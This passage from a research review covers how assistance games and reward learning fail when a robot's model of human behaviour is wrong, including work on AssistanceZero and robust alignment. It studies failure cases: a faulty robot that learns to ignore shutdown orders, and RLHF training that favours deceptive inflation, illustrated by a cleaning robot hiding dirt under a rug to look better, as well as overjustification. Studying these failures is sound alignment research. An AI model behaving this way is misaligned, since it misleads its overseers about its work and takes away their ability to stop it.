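This advice is limited because the extra features in the simulation were random numbers unrelated to anything the person wanted. In a real home, an extra feature might correlate closely with one the person cares about, and the robot could then take much longer to tell them apart.

How a robot estimates the person's preferences also matters. The optimal robot in these simulations averages over its posterior. A simpler one ignores the prior and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights $\theta$ that make the orders it has seen most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that the simpler robot acts the same way even if it is wrong about $\beta$, which describes how rational the person is. The probabilities of the orders depend only on the ratio $\theta/\beta$. If the true $\beta$ is 2 and the robot assumes 1, all its estimated weights are half as large,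 which doesn't change which action looks best. The optimal robot lacks this protection, because $\beta$ determines how much weight it gives the evidence relative to its prior. So the robot that is best when the model is correct may be a worse choice when the model could be wrong.

The simpler robot also obeys a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues turned this into a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With the right features, it should nearly always have chosen the action the person ordered. If it often would have chosen something else, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, mixing the two policies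 this way improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose a fault makes a robot treat two different actions as one, and whenever it tries to perform that action, it performs the worse of the two. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the better one. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

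### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

The shopping assistant's mistake was to treat its owner's reliability as known. If it had estimated reliability too, it would still have preferred price to quality, but it would have found that the owner chose by price only 60% of the time, little better than chance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of signal in a robot that learns the person's preferences and $\beta$ together. In the paper's convention, a low $\beta$ means that the person's behaviour looks random. If $\beta$ is low under every hypothesis, the robot concludes that its set of hypotheses may be incomplete.

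In one experiment, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee to a table. Its model of human preferences included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from the person. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct hypothesis for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence under every hypothesis, as it should have, because none of them included distance from the person.

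The method failed for some demonstrations when the person started in a different position but the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that people were protecting the laptop.

In another study, twelve more people pushed the moving arm to correct it. When the correction concerned something missing from the robots' model, a robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted than one that assumed a fixed value. When the model included it, the two performed equally well. People also reported that the robot that estimated $\beta$ made fewer unwanted changes to the rest of its behaviour.

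How the robot responds to a problem is as important as detecting it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, discard the input and carry on with its task. Discarding the input is sensible if the person nudged the robot by accident, but dangerous if they are trying to stop it for a reason it cannot represent.

The method works best when the list of hypotheses is short. With a rich enough list, some wrong hypothesis will fit almost any single demonstration, and only a large and varied set of demonstrations can rule out all the wrong ones. A low $\beta$ also doesn't show whether the robot is missing a preference or has the wrong model of how people act on their preferences.

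More recent methods try to identify what demonstrations have not taught the robot and ask people about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measure how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If people always keep the cup upright but hold it at many different heights, they have taught the robot about angle but perhaps not about height. The robot says in ordinary language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions or passive observation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses variation across demonstrations, both to correct the robot's posterior and to direct people's attention when the robot asks them to compare options.

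Both methods require the relevant feature to be on the robot's list already. They can detect that nobody has taught the robot about height, but not that the robot has no concept of height.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the list of possible goals change during a conversation. In their open-universe assistance games, a language model reads the conversation, proposes possible goals in words, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later mention that it must be dairy-free. The designers do not have to foresee any of these goals. The reward is the number of the person's current goals that the assistant satisfies.

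Ma and colleagues do not claim that this procedure is optimal or that it converges on the right goals. It also relies on the language model to generate the candidate goals. The model can generate a goal that the shopper has only hinted at, but if it never generates the right one, the assistant will choose the most likely goal from those generated.

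## Failures from a wrong model of human behaviour

A machine needs an observation model to infer people's preferences from their actions. If that model is wrong, the machine may settle on a wrong preference even when the right one is among those it considers. The usual model, noisy rationality, treats mistakes as random. But people often repeat the same mistake, and a machine may interpret the repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong using behaviour alone, however much data it has.

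### One pattern of behaviour, many possible preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner $p$, which turns those preferences into action, including any biases and mistakes. The person's policy $\pi$ is what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person when $p(R) = \pi$.

The machine in this analysis already has a perfect description of $\pi$, so further observation would add nothing. It still cannot find $R$, because any reward function fits $\pi$ if the planner produces $\pi$ regardless of preferences.

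Suppose a visitor always takes tea when they could have coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| What the visitor wants | How the visitor chooses | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes the drink they like best | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes the drink they like least | Coffee |
| Neither more than the other | Takes tea by reflex | Either |

More tests will not help the robot tell the rational tea lover from the perverse coffee lover. If it charges extra for tea, both still buy it. If it asks what they like, both say tea, because speaking is also behaviour and the perverse visitor says whatever serves them worst.

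Every description of a person has a mirror image like this. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person who wants exactly the opposite, and pursues it exactly backwards, acts the same way in every situation.

Nobody seriously suspects visitors of this, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning a pair into its mirror image takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Some absurd pairs are also about as simple as any that fit the person's behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts out $\pi$. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, so they never make a mistake.

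The true description is probably longer, because it has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product, along with many other biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a preference for simplicity would therefore lead the machine away from the truth. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, and in a suitably odd language the true description could be the shortest.

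A robot that knows nothing about the planner can do very badly. This follows from a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a robot can earn between 0 and 1 in each of ten rounds, and the right reward function is either $R$ or its opposite, $1-R$. A robot that earns 7 under $R$ earns 3 under $1-R$. If a perfect robot would earn 10 in either case, this one loses 3 under $R$ and 7 under $1-R$. The two losses always add up to 10, so no robot can guarantee a loss below 5, half the worst possible loss.

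People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Designers would have to build such assumptions into the machine. They could easily assume that people are not perverse, which rules out the coffee lover, but would find it harder to say whether someone who smokes every morning wants the cigarette or wants to be free of it. The answer also affects whether the machine should defer to that person. Milli and colleagues had shown that a robot serving an irrational person should sometimes disobey, and Armstrong and Mindermann add that such a robot would take control away from the person.

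### Mistakes that look like wishes

Even two rational people with opposite preferences can act the same way if they believe different things. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. A robot with the wrong model of her beliefs would infer the opposite of what she wants.

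Ignorance and habit cause trouble because they lead people to repeat mistakes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeated mistakes mislead a machine that assumes noisy rationality. The machine counts each choice as new evidence of what the person wants, but choices that all have one cause, such as not knowing about an alternative, are closer to a single piece of evidence.

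Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a common case in which the machine is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

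An invented example shows how fast this error grows. Suppose a robot starts 80% sure that the shopper prefers the cheap pack, and assumes that people pick the pack they prefer 90% of the time. A second robot makes the same assumptions but also allows a 30% chance that the shopper has never noticed the cheap pack and so always buys the other.

| Flashy packs bought in a row | Probability of preferring them, if the robot assumes the shopper saw both | Same, with a 30% chance that they never noticed the cheap one |
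|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 41% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 31% |

The second robot's probability eventually falls because a shopper who knew about both packs would sometimes pick the cheap one by mistake. Never picking the cheap pack suggests that the shopper never noticed it.

Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in small simulated grids, where a robot learned from a simulated person's route. In one test, the person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and considered only routes that finished there. The best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot knew of a route that avoided the lava and assumed the person had rejected it, so it formed badly wrong beliefs about the reward.

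In tests with randomly chosen options, the typical loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its plan. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly assumed that the best route was open to the person, and the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. In the extreme case, the robot infers that the person picked the worst option available, and its beliefs shift towards the opposite of the true reward.

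Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. Each harmful confusion is then offset by an equally helpful one that makes the robot more confident of something true. Designers cannot rely on this balance, since people often overlook the option that would have suited them best. If the person chooses something the robot had treated as impossible, however, that is a clear warning, and the robot can then fall back on a safe plan.

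A robot can also mistake short-sightedness for preference. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person who plans no more than four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom of a grid and heads for it. A noisily rational person would do so only if the reward at the top were not much larger, so a robot that assumes noisy rationality undervalues the top reward. In randomly generated problems and a simulated driving task, Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's learning far more than the biases themselves did. When the robot knew a person's bias, the bias sometimes helped it learn.

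### Judges who see only part of what happened

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems have done, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges may not see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge as noisily rational, based on what the judge believes happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both.

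Suppose a cleaning robot's owner sees only the floor. Putting the dirt in the bin is worth 1 to the owner, and sweeping it under the rug is worth $-0.5$. Using the bin leaves a visible patch one time in five, but using the rug never does. If the owner scores a spotless floor 1 and any other floor 0, the bin averages 0.8 and the rug averages 1, so training favours the rug, an example of deceptive inflation. A robot that used the bin but spent half the afternoon photographing every clean corner, when the owner would rather it did the laundry, would be overjustifying.

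One remedy is to include the judge's limited view in the observation model. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a spotless floor hides dirt under the rug, and now scores what they expect. Let $x$ be the value of using the bin and $y$ the value of using the rug. The owner's score for a spotless floor is

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.85.$$

The true values, 1 and $-0.5$, fit this equation, but so does 0.85 for both, which would mean the owner doesn't mind dirt hidden under the rug. If the owner sometimes notices a lump in the rug, thinks there is a 50% chance of hidden dirt and gives a score of 0.25, the robot has a second equation and can solve for both values.

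Lang and colleagues find that the feedback sometimes determines what the judge values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback removes the ambiguity. Their analysis assumes that the machine has an accurate model of how limited the judge's view is. The robot in the example also needs an accurate model of how suspicious the owner is, and if that model is wrong, the robot will solve the wrong equations.

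### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small modelling error can lead to a huge error in the inferred preferences, but argue that this is unlikely in practice.

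Hong and colleagues consider a robot that chooses the reward parameter $\tilde\theta$ that makes a person's actions most probable under its model $\tilde\pi$, while the person actually has the parameter $\theta^*$ and acts according to $\pi^*$. When actions vary continuously, they can always construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward parameter the robot gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that the model is still almost exactly right overall. A number in that interval is almost conclusive evidence of a low $\theta$, but the robot treats it like any other number.

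Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived. They prove a reassuring bound for cases where the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of $\theta$, with curvature of at least $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations $s$ that the person meets. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. The condition seems to hold for many kinds of behaviour, though they found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

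Their formula for short-sighted people shows how loose the guarantee can be. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the robot assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, this comes to 100. A divergence of 100 would mean that the model typically made the person's actions $e^{100}$ times too improbable, so the bound rules out very little.

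The experiments are better evidence. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning a task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the robot's model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the robot's estimate of what they were aiming for steadily improved. No experiment showed a small error in the model causing a large error in the inferred reward. But each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which limited the ways the robot's estimate could be wrong.

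Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University are more pessimistic. Their paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies when a robot with unlimited data will work out the best policy for a person despite having a wrong model of that person's behaviour. If the robot assumes perfect rationality, it has no guarantee once that assumption is even slightly wrong. If it assumes noisy rationality instead, it will find the right policy for anyone who tries every action occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever their other mistakes. This excludes someone with a bad habit, because their most frequent action is a mistake. If the robot must rank all policies correctly, not just find the best, $\beta$ is the only part of the noisy-rationality model that can be wrong.

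These guarantees also require the robot to know how the person discounts the future. In their later work, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. Let $f$ be the robot's model and $g$ the way the person really behaves, each turning a reward function into a policy. The main requirement for $f$ to tolerate $g$ with error $\varepsilon$ is that

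$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

Two imaginary runners show why. Ana enjoys an evening run, which is worth 90 to her, but the next day's soreness is worth $-100$. Ben hates running, at $-90$, but feels so much better the next day that this is worth 100. Both apply a discount factor of 0.9 to the next day's rewards, so the two effects cancel for each, and each runs on about half of all evenings. A robot that sees only how often they run has to infer the same preferences for both. But if it plans for them with a discount factor of 0.95, a run is worth $90 - 95 = -5$ to Ana and $+5$ to Ben. With a factor of 0.901, the values would be only $-0.1$ and $+0.1$, but if their feelings were fifty times as strong, the values would again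 be $-5$ and $+5$.

Misjudging how actions affect the world causes the same problem. Suppose two people step right on icy ground, where each is equally likely to slide straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One values each outcome at 1. The other values going straight at $-1$ and each diagonal at 2, which also averages 1. On dry ground, where a step right goes straight, the first person would want to step right and the second would not. A robot that mistakes the ice for dry ground cannot tell the two people apart.

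Skalse and Abate also prove that a system that assumes noisy rationality can infer the wrong preferences even when behaviour deviates only slightly from that assumption. Someone with a faint preference for tea might choose tea 50.1% of the time, and someone with a faint preference for coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time, so a tiny change in behaviour reverses the inferred preference. A mistake about such weak preferences would do little harm. But designers cannot restore the guarantee by ruling out weak preferences, because strong feelings can cancel out, as Ana's do, so that a faint preference decides the choice.

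Hong and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because they require behaviour to respond to every change in preferences. This condition excludes Ana and Ben. Ana, for example, would run just as often if she enjoyed it twice as much and were twice as sore. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes that distance without changing what anyone wants, and a faint liking is numerically close to a faint dislike even though the two are opposites.

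The pessimistic theorems describe the worst case, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. Designers could exclude such pairs, for instance by assuming that nobody's feelings about running are as strong as Ana's, but they would then have to be sure that they had not excluded the true reward function. The experiments support learning rewards in narrow tasks with few unknowns, but nobody has shown that a nearly correct model of human behaviour is good enough for learning everything that people want.

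### What each repair assumes

One response is to make the model more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models that include known biases, such as risk aversion and discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. Such a model still depends on its designers having thought of the biases that matter.

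A machine could instead learn the biases from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan and what they prefer in separate steps. One method starts with tasks where the goal is known. A robot that watches Ana play chess, and knows that she wants to win, might find that she looks only two moves ahead. It could then allow for this when interpreting her choice of career, but this assumes that she plans her career as she plays chess. Another method starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the model of people's planning until it fits their behaviour, which assumes that they are already close to rational. Shah and colleagues found that learning biases is difficult without such prior knowledge.

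Other kinds of evidence, including what people say, could make up for what actions fail to show. Shah relies on them for people's views about distant futures, where noisy rationality is a poor guide. Suppose someone campaigns for a cause one evening in ten and watches television on the other nine, and each evening of campaigning raises the chance of a good distant future by one in a million. The robot takes an evening of television to be worth 2. If choice probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, odds of nine to one mean that television is worth $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$, more than campaigning. If the robot assumes that $\beta$ is 1, it infers that an evening of campaigning is worth about $-0.2$ to the person and the good future about $-200{,}000$, as if the person wanted to prevent it. If it assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5, which means less noisy choices, it infers that campaigning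 is worth about $0.9$ and the good future about $+900{,}000$. A wrong $\beta$ is often harmless because it rescales all values together, but this robot has already fixed the value of television.

Asking the person directly avoids dividing by one in a million. But a commenter replied to Shah that words are vague, and that people can compare two futures properly only with the right information about them. A person who sees an appealing description of a terrible future is like the owner who sees only a clean floor. The machine must also assume that people mostly say what they mean.

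Using several sources helps if they fail independently. If at most one of three sources can be wrong, any two that agree must be right. Everitt and colleagues found that richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic errors in what a machine observes, but these results assume a limit on how many situations give misleading signals. With people, one blind spot can affect every source. The shopper who never noticed the cheap peanuts will buy the expensive ones, recommend them to friends and name them when the robot asks.

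A robot might also look at how people reach their decisions. If it could inspect Alice's reasoning at the poker table, it could see whether she was calculating odds from the cards or judging Bob's confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the robot knows what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is hard to work out when the reasoning happens in a human brain.

Shah's most ambitious suggestion is to use capable AI to build the observation model while people can still switch the AI off. This assumes AI will be able to do the job before it becomes too dangerous to rely on. Better prediction would not be enough, because the machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already predicts behaviour perfectly. The AI would also need a way to identify what people count as a mistake. It might learn this from how people criticise and excuse each other, but these judgements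 vary. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Designers would have to decide whose judgements the AI should use, and whether to use the ones people made before or after hearing an argument.

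## What preference uncertainty has achieved in working systems

Most of the evidence that a wrong learning rule can mislead a machine comes from theorems and small simulations. Until recently, the evidence that preference uncertainty can work was just as limited, because researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. An assistant for the building game Minecraft has since handled vastly more possible goals. Language models are a harder case, because their designers do not write the models' reasoning.

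### A Minecraft assistant that works out what to build

*AssistanceZero* describes a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player sees the blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what the player builds and breaks. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each correct block placed or broken earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them both a point.

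No computer could work through a list of $10^{400}$ houses, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each block type in each cell from the game so far. The estimates take only 11,000 numbers. The network learned from games in which a simulated player built houses that the researchers already had. The prior therefore came from those houses and the observation model from the simulated player.

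The assistant plans with a method from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. It simulates sequences of moves and scores each by its average value over the predicted houses. If a cell has a 60% chance of needing stone, placing stone there is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points. At 40% it is worth $-0.2$, so the assistant should wait for the player's next moves. A single move by the player can change the assistant's predictions for a whole wall. In one game the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others.

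The researchers compared this assistant with two that they trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. One predicted the player's next move and made it when confident. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated player, the averages were:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the player placed or broke |
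|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the player | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

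These results show that a machine can be useful while unsure of its goal, even when there are too many possible goals to list, but not how much of the benefit came from the uncertainty. The comparison with the imitator doesn't settle this, because the imitator had only nine recorded games with an expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero practised in simulation and received a score based on the true house. The researchers also trained an assistant with the same game, hidden goal and scoring, using a standard method that does not predict the goal separately. It built none of the house, and no more than about 7% after many adjustments, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero in the same test. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. An uncertain objective was not enough without a good way to estimate the goal and plan around the estimate.

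The study did not compare its assistant with one that planned just as carefully for only the most likely house, which would have been a fairer test. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot with a single best estimate of a person's preferences never defers to that person if the person is fallible. The Minecraft game has no off switch, so it could not have tested whether uncertainty about preferences changes how a robot defers.

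The study contains some evidence about misspecification. The researchers built eight simulated players and trained an assistant with each. Two of the players pursued the blueprint as well as they could, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. Both predicted real people's moves poorly and had practically finished the house after ten minutes, when real people had finished 80%. When the researchers paired every assistant with every simulated player, the assistants trained with these two helped least. The best assistants had trained with players that copied the recorded moves of five people and also planned ahead. A wrong observation model therefore made the help worse in simulation, but real people tried only the assistant that the researchers had already picked as the most promising.

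The test of the prior was easier because the final houses, although new to the assistant, came from the same collection as the training houses. Participants followed a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and never changed their minds. The assistant can represent only arrangements of blocks as goals, so it cannot represent a player's preference for building the roof alone. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since anyone could break a wrong block.

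### Guarantees when preferences change

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved their guarantee of about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in a setting where people's preferences change from round to round, whereas a Minecraft player wants the same house from start to finish.

Suppose a visitor wants one of ten drinks each morning and can press one of nine buttons. The assistant sees the button, serves a drink and learns whether it was the right one. The two have to develop a code that links buttons to drinks as they go. The best code is easy to find here, but in general one response may suit several wishes. Choosing the best nine responses is then as hard as choosing nine sets that together cover as many items as possible. This classic problem is the source of the 63% limit.

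In the proof, the human keeps to each code for long stretches while the assistant learns it by trial and error. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ at most, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Cutting the average to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on how to announce a change of code, the total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

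The drinks example also shows why the preferences must be fixed in advance. If an opponent could choose each morning's wish after seeing the earlier rounds, the guarantees would fail. Ten drinks do not fit on nine buttons, so however the visitor and the assistant are likely to act next, at least one drink has at most a 50% chance of arriving when the visitor wants it. The opponent always picks that drink, which holds the pair to a success rate of 50%. Yet some fixed code would have been right on at least 90% of mornings, because it only had to give up the drink that was wanted least often. Even the weaker guarantee requires 63% of that code's success rate, which is at least 57%, so the pair falls short.

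People's preferences do not change adversarially like this. The result rules out a general guarantee when earlier rounds can affect later preferences, but it does not imply that an assistant will fail whenever it influences what someone wants.

The theorems also don't address misspecification. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, unlike the machine in an ordinary assistance game, so it can learn what the buttons mean without an observation model. The human also has to follow an algorithm the researchers designed, which real people may not do.

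### Representing doubt in a reward model

Developers often train a language model by first fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$, and the usual assumption is that people are noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from an earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

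$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\tau},$$

where a larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to the earlier version.

A single reward model is a point estimate, with no measure of how reliable it is. If 52% of choices favour answer A over answer B, A's score is 0.08 higher. Distinguishing 52% from an even split with the usual statistical confidence takes about 2,500 comparisons, but the score is the same whether A won 26 out of 50 or 26,000 out of 50,000. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and the earlier version gave both answers equally often, the trained model will give A five times as often as B.

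Designers can represent the missing doubt in several ways. They can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that may disagree where the evidence is thin. They can use a Bayesian reward model, which gives probabilities to different scoring functions. Or they can define a set of plausible preferences around the best estimate and prepare for the worst case in it. An invented example with three equally likely scoring functions shows how much depends on what the system does with the doubt:

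| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A system that maximises the average score gives answer A, just as it would with a single reward model that scored A at 6 and B at 5. As in the coin-toss example, doubt that the system cannot reduce affects its choice only through the average. A system that chooses by the worst-case score gives answer B. If the system could ask which scorer was right, it would give A in the first two cases and B in the third, for an average of 7.3. Caution protects against a bad outcome, but doubt gives the system a reason to consult someone only if it can ask.

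None of these methods helps with an error that all the scorers share. If the scorers all learn from judges who saw only part of what happened, they can all give the same wrong answer.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, use a worst-case set. They start from an estimate $p^*$ of how often people prefer each answer to each other answer. These rates do not have to come from a single score, so they can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Leaving aside the terms that keep the model close to its earlier version, the aim is

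$$\max_\pi\, \min_\nu\, \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; P_p(\pi \succ \nu), \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{\,p : D(p \,\|\, p^*) \le \rho\,\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's way of answering, $\nu$ is the strongest rival, and $P_p(\pi \succ \nu)$ is how often people with preferences $p$ would prefer $\pi$'s answers to $\nu$'s. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every $p$ whose divergence from the estimate is at most $\rho$. A solution guarantees a minimum win rate for all preferences in the set. Exact solutions are generally too hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate version and bound the error.

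The first test used 60 small problems, each with three answers and one preference so slight that a small error could reverse it. The baseline method treated the estimated preferences as exact. When the preferences in the test could vary as much as the training had allowed for, the robust method had a better worst case on all 60 problems and closed more than 90% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result. Too much caution was harmful, and a system trained with $\rho = 0.4$ did not beat the baseline on any of the 60 problems when preferences could vary by only 0.05.

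In a second test, the estimate was an equal mix of three simulated groups, which liked detailed, concise and balanced answers. The researchers varied the proportions at random, and the robust system's answers were preferable to the baseline's under at least 77% of the new mixes. The test did not add a group with unforeseen preferences.

The third test came closer to misspecification. Ahmed and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise posts, then had three other language models that had played no part in training judge the results. Nothing ensured that these judges' preferences were in the set. They preferred the robust model's summaries 58% to 73% of the time in five of six comparisons, and 49% in the sixth. This is encouraging, but the judges were not people, and the errors that matter most may be the ones that both people and language models miss. The proven guarantees cover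 none of the three experiments.

The robust model has no more reason to defer than the baseline. Training gives it a fixed, cautious way of answering, and it does not query users to narrow the set.

### Training a model to ask

The usual training method does little to reward a language model for asking questions, because people judge one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A guess satisfies the user half the time, but a question can't satisfy the user until the next turn. If judges see only the first reply, guessing scores higher, even if asking would nearly always lead to the right answer.

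*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal to train language models in an assistance game. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant. The two would exchange messages, and another model would score the whole conversation against a description of the task, so an assistant that fooled the user would still score badly. For programming, the score could come from tests that neither the user nor the assistant sees, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user had missed.

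The researchers have not tried this. The simulated user would be the observation model, and in Minecraft the choice of simulated player made a large difference. The task descriptions would be the prior. If the descriptions left out something that real users care about, the assistant would have no reason to ask about it.

### Where a prior would go in a trained network

Even if such training produced a model that asked good questions, its designers would not know why it asked them. Scott Alexander, summarising the objection in Astral Codex Ten, points out that modern training adjusts a network until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, and that this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human preferences. Yudkowsky imagines a machine told to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. It would see that snow is white and make paperclips from then on. He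 writes, "We do not know how to tell the AI this".

Rohin Shah makes a similar point by separating the training process from the network it finds. Training searches for a network that behaves well on the training examples, and the intelligence is in the network. For preference uncertainty to make the system safe, the network itself would have to keep track of what people might want and learn from what they do. But many networks behave the same way on the training examples. One might ask a question because it is unsure what the user wants, while another asks whenever a request is short. They could act very differently on a long request with a dangerous ambiguity. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if he expected advanced AI to come from explicit planning or search.

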